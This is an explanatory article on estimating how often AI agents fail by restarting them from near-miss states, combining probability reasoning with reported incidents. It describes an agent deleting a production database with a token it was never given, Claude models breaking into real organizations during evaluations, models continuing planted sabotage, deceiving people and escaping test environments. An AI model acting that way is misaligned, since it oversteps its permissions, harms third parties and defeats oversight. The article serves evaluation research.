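# Conditional and overall failure rates when AI agents are restarted from near-miss states

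## Agent episodes, near misses and forked continuations

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The software around the model, which developers call a scaffold or a harness, gives it a task, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back to it, repeating this until the work ends. An episode is one complete run of an agent on a task, from its normal start to its end. A few episodes end in serious damage, and people who test agents want to know what fraction do. One method is to restart the agent many times from a point where a run came close to serious failure, and count the bad endings. The fraction of restarts that end badly estimates the probability of failure once an agent is already in that situation. The probability that an ordinary episode fails is usually much lower.

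### Why the same task can end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every possible option, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token. Each chosen token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one, so a small early difference can change a later command, its result, and everything after it.

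In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between identical runs. They ran every combination of three coding models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs graded by automated tests, for a total of 60,000 episodes. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs, depending on the combination. Results still varied at temperature 0, because rounding errors, parallel hardware and the way servers group requests can still change which token ranks highest.

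For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs on the same task first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, both within about the first 1% of the run. Another model, in a pair of temperature-0 runs on a bug in the web framework Django, produced 93 identical tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. One run then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

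Runs that differ in wording can still end the same way, though. DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so the result varied between attempts on about 37% of tasks. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran a different agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from the same benchmark. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 never. For many tasks, then, the result is nearly settled before the agent writes anything. If a harmful failure were settled in this way, the first test run of the task would expose it. Failures that occur in one run out of thousands are much harder to find.

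### The cost of waiting for a rare failure

The probability of failure is the share of episodes that would end in failure if testers could run the agent an unlimited number of times under the same conditions. They can't, so they estimate it from a sample.

Suppose a failure happens in 3 of every 10,000 episodes. Testers who run 10,000 full episodes will see about three failures on average, and they have a 5% chance of seeing none. If they see exactly three, their best estimate is 3 in 10,000, but that estimate is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval shows how imprecise it is. This is a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true probability in about 95 of every 100 samples. Here Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives a range from about 1 to about 9 in 10,000. After 10,000 episodes, the testers still cannot distinguish a failure that happens once in 10,000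 episodes from one that happens nearly nine times as often.

Estimates of a failure rate improve slowly with more runs. With N runs and a failure probability p, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is the square root of (1 − p)/(pN). *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), a paper on network failures, points out that holding this error fixed requires N to grow in proportion to 1/p when p is small. If p is 3 in 10,000, a typical error of 10% of p requires about 333,000 episodes. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 episodes used 25.58 billion tokens. At the same rate, 333,000 episodes would use about 140 billion tokens to measure one kind of failure in one agent. Failures can be much rarer than this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10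 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of containing it.

### Near-miss states and forks

Testers can save most of this effort by starting closer to the failure. The state of an episode is everything at a given moment that affects what happens next: the agent's context (the text the model reads) and memory, the files, the permissions, and the outside systems it can reach. A near-miss state is one from which a defined failure is much more likely than it was at the start of the episode. The name is a little loose, since it also covers states in runs that went on to fail. A fork is a new continuation from a saved or rebuilt state, with fresh randomness.

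Forks measure a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. If 50 of 1,000 episodes involve moving a database, and the agent breaks something in 10 of those 50, then the probability of breakage given a move is 20%, regardless of what happens in the other 950 episodes.

Shen and colleagues used forks to find where in a run coding agents go wrong. They restarted their main agent 15,576 times from points along 47 failed runs and measured how often it succeeded from each point. In one run, on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, 9 of 32 forks succeeded from the state just before step 6. At step 6 the agent ran a file search that led it to the wrong part of the code, and none of the 32 forks from the state after that step succeeded. The agent had not yet damaged anything, and someone reading the log would probably have overlooked the search.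 In 35 of the 47 runs, the step with the largest drop in success rate came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. These failures to fix bugs harmed nobody, but the same method works for any failure that testers can recognize when it occurs.

Forking from a near-miss state takes fewer runs because failures are more common from there. If an agent in some state goes on to fail 15% of the time, about 570 forks from that state bring the typical error down to 10% of the estimate, compared with 333,000 full episodes in the earlier case. Small numbers of forks still leave much uncertainty. For example, five failures in 32 forks give a 95% interval from about 7% to 32%.

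The starting states come from two sources. Testers take a logged state from an agent's own run, as Shen and colleagues did. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, did something similar on a far larger scale. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Their analyses covered about 1.3 million conversations, but they regenerated only one reply per conversation and did not continue to the end.

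A constructed state is one that testers write or set up themselves. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes an example in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Its researchers had one model write realistic records of an agent sabotaging a research project, cut those records at various points, and gave them to the model under test as its own history. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. When the same models started the work from the beginning, the researchers found no sabotage. The institute cautions that models may never meet such histories in real use. Constructed states let testers study situations that appear in no log, so testers have no record of how often agents reach them.

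### What a faithful restart has to restore

A fork can stand in for the original episode only if the restart restores the whole state. The conversation is easy to save, but an agent also changes other things as it works. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' surroundings, lists files, running processes, and data held by remote services. Rewinding the conversation does not undo an update to a remote database. If testers save the parts at different moments, the restored state may be one that never existed, for example one in which a local report disagrees with the database it describes.

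Common tools save only some of these parts. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), methods that save files discard the memory of running programs, and methods that save memory need a separate, uncoordinated copy of the files. Many coding agents run in containers, which are isolated environments on a shared machine. The usual way to copy a container is to stop it, save its files and relaunch it, which loses whatever its programs held in memory. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a way to copy a container while it runs, including its memory, files and internal network connections. For a chip-design program, this cut the time per copy from 86.5 seconds to about one second.

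Shen and colleagues used the slower method of replay. They started a fresh container, repeated the agent's recorded commands in order, and checked the output and changed files against the log after each one. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. They dropped the other 24, which printed values that change between executions. They also gave each fork only the steps remaining from the original run's limit of 100. When they repeated the forks for ten runs with the full 100 steps, the step with the largest drop came later in some of them and earlier in none. An agent's remaining budget affects what happens next, so it is also part of the state.

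Their agents had no network access, so they avoided the hardest part, which is reproducing outside services. A coding agent at a company may read from services that change by the minute. Testers can't rebuild all of these, and they can't safely run the forks on the live ones, where a fork could do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using past tool records, a copy of the code from that time, and read-only access to some services. A third model, shown a real continuation and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

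An inaccurate restart can cause large forecasting errors. In their main forecasts, which did not use this imitation, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. After release, they measured 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of that 21-fold gap to differences between the restart environment and the live one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, their largest error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold. Testers who fork from a state they have only roughly rebuilt may therefore get a precise estimate of the failure rate in a situation the agent was never in.

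### A coding agent with credentials it was not given

In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live (production) database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in PC Gamer, it found an unrelated access token and used it to delete the database and its attached backups in nine seconds. Crane says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions. Tom's Hardware reported that the hosting provider later recovered the data, apparently in full.

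The incident proves that agents can fail in this way, but a single case can't establish how often they do. UK AISI had the same difficulty after an agent in one of its evaluations left traces on the code-hosting site GitHub and interacted with users there. It wrote that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not yet say how likely such behavior was elsewhere.

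A fictional company has good logs of 100,000 episodes of its coding agent, all on ordinary programming tasks. In 200 of them, the agent reaches a state in which it holds production credentials that nobody gave it, perhaps because it found a password in an old configuration file. The company counts an episode as a failure if the agent deletes production data before the episode ends, even if someone can restore the data afterwards. In most of the 200 episodes, the agent ignores the credentials or reports them.

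The company's testers draw a random sample of the 200 states, rebuild each one with a replica in place of the real production system, and fork the agent many times from each. In 15% of the forks, the agent deletes the production data.

A manager deciding whether to keep using the agent needs to know what the 15% implies about tomorrow's episodes, which may never come near a production password.

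## What a forked continuation measures

To turn the 15% into a forecast for ordinary episodes, the company also needs to know how often an episode reaches stray production credentials and how often the agent deletes production data without ever holding them. The 15% is an average over 200 quite different situations, so it helps to start with one of them.

### The failure probability of one state

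The per-state failure probability, written q(s), is the chance that an episode in state s ends in failure. If the agent deletes the production data in 18 of 20 forks from state s, the estimated q(s) is 90%.

Suppose the company's 200 episodes fall into three groups. In 120 of them, the agent finds the password while reading files for a job unrelated to databases, and 2% of forks end in deletion. In 60, the job involves a test database, and 16% of forks end in deletion. In the other 20, the agent has just failed to reset a test database because it lacked permission, the credentials it has found would get it past the error, and 90% of forks end in deletion.

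The conditional failure rate is the share of episodes entering the near-miss set that end in failure. It equals the average of q(s), with each state weighted by how often it is the first near-miss state that an episode enters. These weights make up the entrance distribution. For the company they are 60%, 30% and 10%, so the conditional failure rate is

0.60 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.15

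The most dangerous group supplies only a tenth of the entrances but 0.09 of the 0.15, which is more than half of the deletions.

Using the first near-miss state counts each episode once, even if the agent drops the credentials and finds them again later. The forks have to start from that state too. If testers forked just before the agent ran a delete command, nearly every fork would fail, and the average would describe a later and much worse situation than finding credentials.

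### From near misses to all episodes

Every episode either enters the near-miss set or doesn't. Failures therefore fall into two groups that do not overlap, and their probabilities add up. With F for failure and M for entering the near-miss set,

P(F) = P(F and M) + P(F and not M)

The probability that F and M both happen is the probability of M multiplied by the probability of F given M. Putting that into the first line gives

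P(F) = P(M) × P(F given M) + P(F and not M)

By the law of total probability, the overall failure rate is the reach rate times the conditional failure rate, plus the rate of failures that don't pass through the near-miss state.

The same law explains why the conditional failure rate is an average of q(s). Among episodes that enter the near-miss set, each one has exactly one first near-miss state. Adding up over those states,

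P(F given M) = the sum, over all s, of P(s is the first near-miss state, given M) × q(s)

This step holds only if the saved state is complete. For instance, if it leaves out how many steps the agent has left, two episodes can look identical at the moment of entry but have different chances of failure, so no single q(s) is right for both.

For the company, the reach rate is 200 in 100,000, or 0.002. Multiplying by the conditional failure rate gives 0.002 × 0.15 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

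The agent can also delete production data with credentials that somebody gave it on purpose, for example when a cleanup script it was told to run points at the wrong database. The company's log contains five such deletions, or 0.5 in 10,000 episodes, so the overall failure rate is 3.5 in 10,000, about one episode in 2,900. The forks could not have detected these deletions, because every fork started with the agent holding stray credentials. Testers who know nothing about other routes can therefore use the product, 3 in 10,000, only as a lower bound on the overall rate.

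When a failure is this common, the company can check the answer against its log, which should contain about 35 deletions. But if only 1 in 1,000 continuations from these states led to a deletion, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 200 logged episodes ended in one, and the company would learn very little about the danger from the log.

The reach rate and the conditional failure rate both depend on what testers count as a near miss. Suppose they count one only once the agent has logged in to the production database with the stray credentials. If that happens in 40 of the 200 episodes, and all 30 expected deletions come after a login, the reach rate falls to 4 in 10,000 and the conditional failure rate rises to 75%. Their product, the overall failure rate, is still 3 in 10,000. Two teams could therefore test the same agent and report conditional failure rates of 15% and 75%.

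### The factor that a restart removes

Some researchers restart models during training because the restarted runs don't depend on the reach rate. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) worked with models that answer questions about images and can call tools such as a web search. During ordinary training, the models called a tool in only about 20% to 35% of runs. To collect more examples of successful tool use, the researchers took failed runs, kept the text up to the start of a tool call (the prefix), and had the model write new continuations from there.

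They proved a short proposition about why this helps. Let r be the share of ordinary runs that call a tool (the paper uses the letter q for this), and let c be the share of those runs that reach the right answer. An ordinary run both calls a tool and succeeds with probability rc, so the chance of at least one such success in N runs is

1 − (1 − rc)ᴺ

Every continuation from a fixed prefix calls a tool, so r becomes 1. If continuations from this prefix succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N of them is

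1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The proposition is that restarting does at least as well as running from the beginning whenever p is at least rc. This follows because 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ never falls as x rises. The condition is easy to meet. Kang and colleagues define c as the average of p over the prefixes the model reaches, so an average prefix has p = c, which is larger than rc whenever some runs call no tool.

Their outcome is a correct answer, but the same algebra applies to a deleted database. Twenty full episodes have a 0.6% chance of including a deletion through stray credentials, while twenty forks from a state with q(s) = 15% have a 96% chance. A researcher who only wants examples can ignore r, but a tester who wants a forecast has to measure r separately and multiply q(s) by it.

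### Three ways to misread the 15%

The most obvious mistake is to read the 15% as the overall failure rate. A manager who did so would expect 1,500 deletions in the next 10,000 episodes, about 430 times the correct expectation of 3 or 4.

The same mistake can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose that in 30% of episodes a person is editing the same file as the agent, and that in 1% of those the agent overwrites the person's work. Forks would give a conditional failure rate of 1%, compared with 15% for deletion through stray credentials, even though overwriting happens in 30 of every 10,000 episodes, ten times as often as the deletion.

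Another mistake is to treat one state's q(s) as the average over all states. A tester who picks one state from the company's most dangerous group and forks it 1,000 times will get a figure near 90%, with a confidence interval only about four percentage points wide. That interval covers only the randomness among forks from this state, and more of those forks will never reveal how the state differs from the other 199. The risk of being misled is greater because people tend to choose dramatic states to study.

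The range of actions an agent might take right after a restart also varies from state to state. Kang and colleagues sampled 16 new tool calls from each of a set of fixed prefixes and had a language model group them by purpose. The calls formed about three groups per prefix on average, but for roughly 30% of the prefixes, all 16 fell into the same group.

It is also easy to confuse the probability of failure given a near miss with the probability of a near miss given failure. In 100,000 episodes, the company expects 200 with stray credentials and 35 deletions, 30 of which involve stray credentials. The probability that a deletion involved stray credentials is 30/35, or 86%, while the probability that an episode with stray credentials ends in deletion is 30/200, or 15%.

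Accident investigations naturally produce the 86% figure, because investigators start from the failures and work backward. The figure is useful for deciding what to fix, since removing every stray password from the company's files could prevent up to 86% of deletions. But it can change even if the agent's behavior around stray credentials doesn't. If deletions by other routes rose from 0.5 to 27 in 10,000, the 86% would drop to 10%, while the 15% would stay the same.

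### Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published forks, fresh runs and counts on the same set of incidents. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

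The incidents involved three models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, decided it was in a simulation, and continued. An internal research model, the newest of the three, got into one company's system, later recognized that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but listed the newest model's decision to stop among its reasons for cautious optimism.

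Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, describes restarting the research model from the moment when it had recognized the company and letting it take up to 10 more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. The logged run, in which it backed off, was one of many possible continuations from that moment, and apparently a lucky one.

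The 5.5% is still not enough to calculate q(s), because the reruns ended after 10 actions and the test could have gone on much longer. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point may still be likely to stop eventually, if each decision is fairly independent of the last. For example, if every further block of 10 actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth. The remaining 94.5% is also not a rate of damage, since a model can keep going for 10 actions without achieving anything.

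The assessment also describes weaknesses in the method. In reruns of more than one step, another Claude model simulated the tool responses and could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. Language models graded most of the results, and the researchers could not check every grade by hand. They are more confident in differences between two conditions than in any single rate.

They add that their reruns begin partway through, often after the model has started to misbehave, so some of the misbehavior may come from a tendency to continue. An estimate of q(s) should include this effect, because an agent that actually reached the state would have the same history. However, the result does not measure the chance that the model would begin such an attack.

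The value of q(s) can depend heavily on details in the transcript. The research model never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and it always backed off when they wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real.

A single number for how Mythos 5 behaves in that incident would hide how much its behavior varied with the timing of a reminder and the point where the rerun started. After a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% if it had taken one turn since, and in 40% if it had taken three. With no reminder it never stopped. When restarted from one moment in its transcript, it acted outside the test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, depending on what evidence the researchers had added. When restarted from a moment nine actions later,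 it did so in about 45%.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. In 48% of reruns it only read pages or user data, and in 21% it did something more aggressive, such as changing data or trying to get past a login. If reading alone doesn't count as a failure, the rate from the same forks drops from about 69% to 21%.

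Anthropic also replayed the same moments with other models. From the point where the research model had backed off, the newer Mythos 5.1 did so about 14% of the time, and Mythos 5 less than 1%. Anthropic cautions that such replays don't reliably show how likely a model is to behave this way, because the model is continuing from a history that another model produced.

### Fresh runs in a built exercise

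To see how models behave when they start a task from the beginning, Anthropic built a new capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet. Models could solve it only by going outside the task's stated limits. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system.

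Each run started at the beginning rather than from a fork, so the 82% already accounts for whether the model reached a dangerous position. But it is still a conditional rate, because it applies only to models placed in this exercise. An automated auditor model controlled the surroundings and actively tried to bring out bad behavior, which probably raised the rates above what a fixed exercise would produce. In every run with severe harm, the model also correctly treated something about the simulated situation as fake. Anthropic does not know how often real users create the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear limits.

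The same model behaved very differently in other built exercises. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs of a set of coding tasks. It never attacked in a simplified copy of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. These rates and the 82% can all be accurate, because each was measured in a different exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and other researchers at UK AISI also used simulated copies to investigate an incident in the institute's own testing. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked people in these copies, even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This finding is also conditional on the copies.

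In the original UK AISI test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 complete runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. This is an estimate of the overall failure rate for this one evaluation, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so predicting another run of the same evaluation doesn't require multiplying it by a reach rate. It is only a conditional rate for estimating how often Mythos 5 does this across all its work, which also depends on how often the model gets a task like this one.

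### What the scans counted

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. Its July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents across six runs. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same company. The review missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among these, a single run from January with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

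Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job). An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

These counts don't give the failure rate of any one model, because the searches pooled the work of several. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, and seven in 481 million is about 1.5 in 100 million. The second fraction is nearly 3,000 times lower, even though six of the seven runs are the same, because the larger search mostly added transcripts to the denominator. Many of those transcripts came from work in which a break-in of this kind could hardly have happened, and a subagent's log may be only part of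 an episode.

| Figure | Type of evidence | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Research model backed off in 5.5% | Forks | Continuations of up to 10 actions from one moment in one run |
| Severe harm in 82% (Mythos 5), 31% (Opus 5) and 33% (Mythos 5.1) | Fresh runs | Runs of one built exercise, with an auditor trying to cause trouble |
| 6 runs in 141,006 | Count | Evaluation runs with possible internet access, several models |
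| 7 runs in about 481 million | Count | Transcripts of many kinds, several models |

These figures count different things as well as having different denominators, so a common denominator would not let us convert one into another. The figures from the forks count decisions to back off, those from the exercise count severely harmful actions in a simulation, and those from the searches count break-ins to real systems that somebody later noticed.

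Even with one agreed definition of failure, linking the forks to the counts would require a reach rate, which is the share of the 141,006 runs that reached a real outside system, including those in which the model noticed and went back to its task. It would also require forks from a fair sample of the moments when runs reached such a system, continued to the end, rather than from one moment in a run that had already become an incident. The fictional company could do the equivalent calculation only because its log recorded all 200 episodes with stray credentials, most of which ended harmlessly.

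## Estimating how often near-miss states are reached

The company's log contains 200 episodes with stray credentials, but nobody labeled them as they happened. The testers have to decide what counts as an entry into the near-miss set, find the entries, and allow for the ones they overlook. If they find only half and don't correct for the rest, the product of the reach rate and the conditional failure rate will be half what it should be.

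### Settling the definition before counting

A log doesn't show how likely failure was at each moment, so testers need a checkable rule for what counts as a near miss. The company might count any state in which a working production credential that nobody gave the agent has appeared in its context. That rule excludes expired passwords but includes a working password buried in a thousand lines of output, even if the agent never mentions it. Another company could reasonably choose a different rule, but the people counting entries into near-miss states and the people running forks must use the same one.

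Suppose one team counts the episodes in which the agent finds credentials, and another restarts the agent only from points after it has logged in to the production database. Multiplying the 0.2% rate of finding credentials by the 75% failure rate after a login gives 15 deletions in 10,000 episodes, five times the correct figure of 3.

The definition of a near miss also can't depend on how the episode ended. Most near misses end harmlessly, and someone who knows the ending may decide that the episode was never close to failure. Writing the definition down before looking at outcomes prevents this.

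Aviation researchers commonly define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, a rule that anyone with accurate flight paths can check. Near misses are harder to count under looser definitions. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) describes a precursor as an event that would have led to serious harm if a few behaviors or conditions had been slightly different, and two careful reviewers could disagree about what counts as "slightly".

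The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has dealt with this problem since 1979, when it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program to study events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the early selection criteria included any event that a reviewer's experience suggested could lead to such damage. For 1987, the program introduced a threshold of a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, which only 33 of that year's 63 precursors met. The criteria and the risk models kept changing, and Sattison concludes that nobody should infer overall risk trends from the program's reports.

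The count fell to five in 1997, the lowest for any year since 1970. In *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives*, Travers (1998), the NRC's executive director for operations, attributed the fall partly to fewer disturbances at the plants, but added that changes in the analysis might also have reduced the number of events that qualified.

### Episodes, turns, hours or users

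Rates computed from the same log can differ greatly depending on the denominator. Suppose the company's episodes average 50 turns and half an hour, where a turn is one model output plus any tool result that follows. The company has 2,000 users, 150 of whom ran at least one of the 200 episodes.

| Denominator | Total in the log | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100,000 | 200 first entries | 0.2% |
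| Turns | 5 million | 200 first entries | 4 per 100,000 turns |
| Hours | 50,000 | 200 first entries | 4 per 1,000 hours |
| Users | 2,000 | 150 users affected | 7.5% |

A manager who wants to forecast tomorrow's episodes needs the rate per episode. A rate per turn or per hour works better when agents run for days without a clear end, or when tasks change length. If the company started giving its agent jobs twice as long, the agent would probably come across more passwords in each one, and the old rate per episode would be too low.

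The company can use the rate per user to work out how many of its customers to warn, but this rate depends heavily on how much each person uses the agent. Someone who runs 500 episodes has far more chances to encounter the problem than someone who runs five.

The overall failure rate has the same unit of exposure as the estimate of how often near-miss states are reached. Multiplying 4 per 100,000 turns by the 15% from the forks gives 6 deletions per million turns, which is the same risk as 3 per 10,000 episodes. The NRC measures exposure in reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), and aviation studies often use flight hours.

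### The interval, and what zero entries mean

With 200 entries in 100,000 episodes, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval for the reach rate of 0.17% to 0.23%. The typical error is about 7% of the estimate. Near misses are more common than failures, so measuring their rate equally precisely takes fewer episodes. Estimating this reach rate with a typical error of 10% would take about 50,000 episodes, compared with 333,000 for the rate of deletion through stray credentials.

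That interval assumes the episodes are independent, but they may not be, because one password in a widely shared file can turn up in dozens of them. If the 200 entries came from 20 passwords, with ten episodes each, the company would have closer to 20 independent observations than 200, and the typical error would be about 22%. Testers can allow for this by calculating the interval from groups of episodes that share files instead of single episodes.

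A smaller company might run 1,000 episodes and see no entries at all. This doesn't show that the reach rate is zero. If each episode enters the near-miss set with probability p, the chance of no entries in N episodes is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If an agent never enters a near-miss state in N independent episodes, the 95% upper limit on its reach rate is about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. The limit is the rate p at which the probability of no entries, (1 − p)^N, equals 5%, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 episodes, the limit is 0.3%. An agent with a true reach rate of 0.2% has a 14% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without an entry.

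The upper limit on the rate of entering the near-miss set also applies to failures that pass through it, since they can't outnumber the episodes that enter it. After 100,000 episodes without an entry, that limit is 3 in 100,000, even if every fork from such a state would fail. This assumes that any entry would have been detected. If the detector catches only 80% of entries, the limit after N episodes with no detected entry rises from 3/N to 3.75/N.

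### Entries that the detector misses

People can't read 100,000 long logs, so the company uses a detector, such as a text search for production passwords or a language model that flags suspicious episodes. Reviewers then check the flags, as Claude did in Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts. If the detector flags 400 episodes and the reviewers confirm 160, the 240 false alarms waste the reviewers' time but don't affect the count.

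The missed entries do affect it. A detector's recall is the share of true entries that it flags. If the recall is 80%, the estimated number of true entries is

160 / 0.80 = 200

To estimate recall, testers can review a random sample of the episodes that the detector did not flag and scale up what they find. This is hard when the state is rare. In this example, the 99,600 unflagged episodes contain 40 missed entries, or one in 2,490. A team that reads 1,000 of these logs has a 67% chance of finding none. It could then conclude, by the rule of three, only that the detector missed at most about 299 entries and that its recall is between 35% and 100%. If the team found one entry, it would estimate that the detector had missed about 100 and that its recall was 62%. The team would have to read about 25,000 logs to find ten of the 40 on average.

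The same check works well for common states. If 20% of episodes entered the state and the detector missed a fifth of them, a sample of 1,000 unflagged logs would include about 48 from episodes that entered it.

Testers can get a better estimate by reading the logs most likely to contain missed entries. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged logs mention a production server, and these contain 30 of the 40 missed entries. Reading 1,000 of these logs would turn up about six entries, each representing five. But if the testers also read 1,000 of the other 94,600 logs and found nothing, by the rule of three there could still be up to 284 more missed entries.

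A second detector can also help estimate how many entries the first one missed. Suppose the second finds 120 true entries, 96 of which are among the 160 found by the first. The first detector has then caught 80% of the second's entries, which suggests a total of 160 / 0.8 = 200. This estimate assumes that the second detector is no more likely to miss an entry the first one missed than any other entry. Both might miss an agent that reads a password and never mentions it, in which case the true total is higher than 200.

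Testers can also plant fake passwords and measure how many of the resulting entries the detector flags. But planted passwords may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make recall look too high.

Uncertainty about recall makes the reach rate uncertain too. If recall is between 70% and 90%, the 160 confirmed flags could represent 178 to 229 entries. This range does not account for the randomness in which episodes were in the log.

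The NRC has a more reliable source of reports than most AI companies. US law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from their license conditions, and NRC inspectors work permanently at each site. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Still, the reports miss some events. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. Nine came from the 165 reports that plants filed that year. The tenth, a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant, came from an inspection finding about a failure the plant had not reported.

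A reporting system can also overlook a whole class of near misses. Cooke, Ross and Stern (2011) warn in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* that a system designed around triggering events could miss safety equipment that was out of order when nobody needed it. Similarly, an AI agent may have a working production password in its context for an hour without meeting an obstacle that would tempt it to use the password.

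### Episodes that enter more than once

An agent may find credentials, lose them when the software trims its context, and find them again, so one episode can enter the near-miss state more than once. Suppose the company's 200 episodes enter it 320 times in total. The expected number of deletions is 15% of the 200 episodes, or 30. Multiplying the 320 entries by 15% would overestimate it at 48.

The error arises because the 15% is the chance that the agent deletes the data at any time before the episode ends, including after later entries. If an agent enters the near-miss set three times in an episode and then deletes the data, the episode has failed once. Forks from the first entry already include what might happen after the second and third, so adding the risk from those entries counts it again. On average, this method counts each failed episode once for every entry it made. The result is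 48 if failed episodes average 1.6 entries each, the same as the average for all 200.

There are two correct ways to pair the counts with the forks:

- First entries, with the chance of failure by the end of the episode: 200 × 0.15 = 30
- All entries, with the chance of failure before the next entry: 320 × 0.094 = 30

Testers measure the 9.4% by forking from a random sample of all 320 entries. They stop each fork when the agent deletes production data, enters the near-miss set again, or finishes. A fork that reaches another entry counts as a non-failure, because the later entry is already in the 320. Each episode's first deletion has exactly one most recent entry before it, so it counts only once. Entries after a deletion don't count, since the episode has already failed.

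A smaller case shows the arithmetic. Imagine an agent that always enters the near-miss set once and then has a 10% chance of deleting the data. If it doesn't, it always enters a second time, with another 10% chance. Its probability of failure is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The agent enters the near-miss state 1.9 times per run on average. Multiplying this by the 0.1 chance of failure before the next entry gives 0.19, which matches the chance of failure by the end of the run after a first entry. Counting every entry but using the chance of failure by the end of the run would give 0.19 for the first entry plus 0.09 for the second, or 0.28. Counting only first entries but using the chance of failure before the next entry would give 0.10, which misses every deletion after the second entry.

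Counting only first entries is usually simpler. Counting all entries allows shorter forks, but the detector has to monitor every fork, and the testers need a rule for when one entry ends and another begins. For example, an agent that opens the same password file twice in a row should probably count as having entered once.

### The dispute over adding up nuclear precursors

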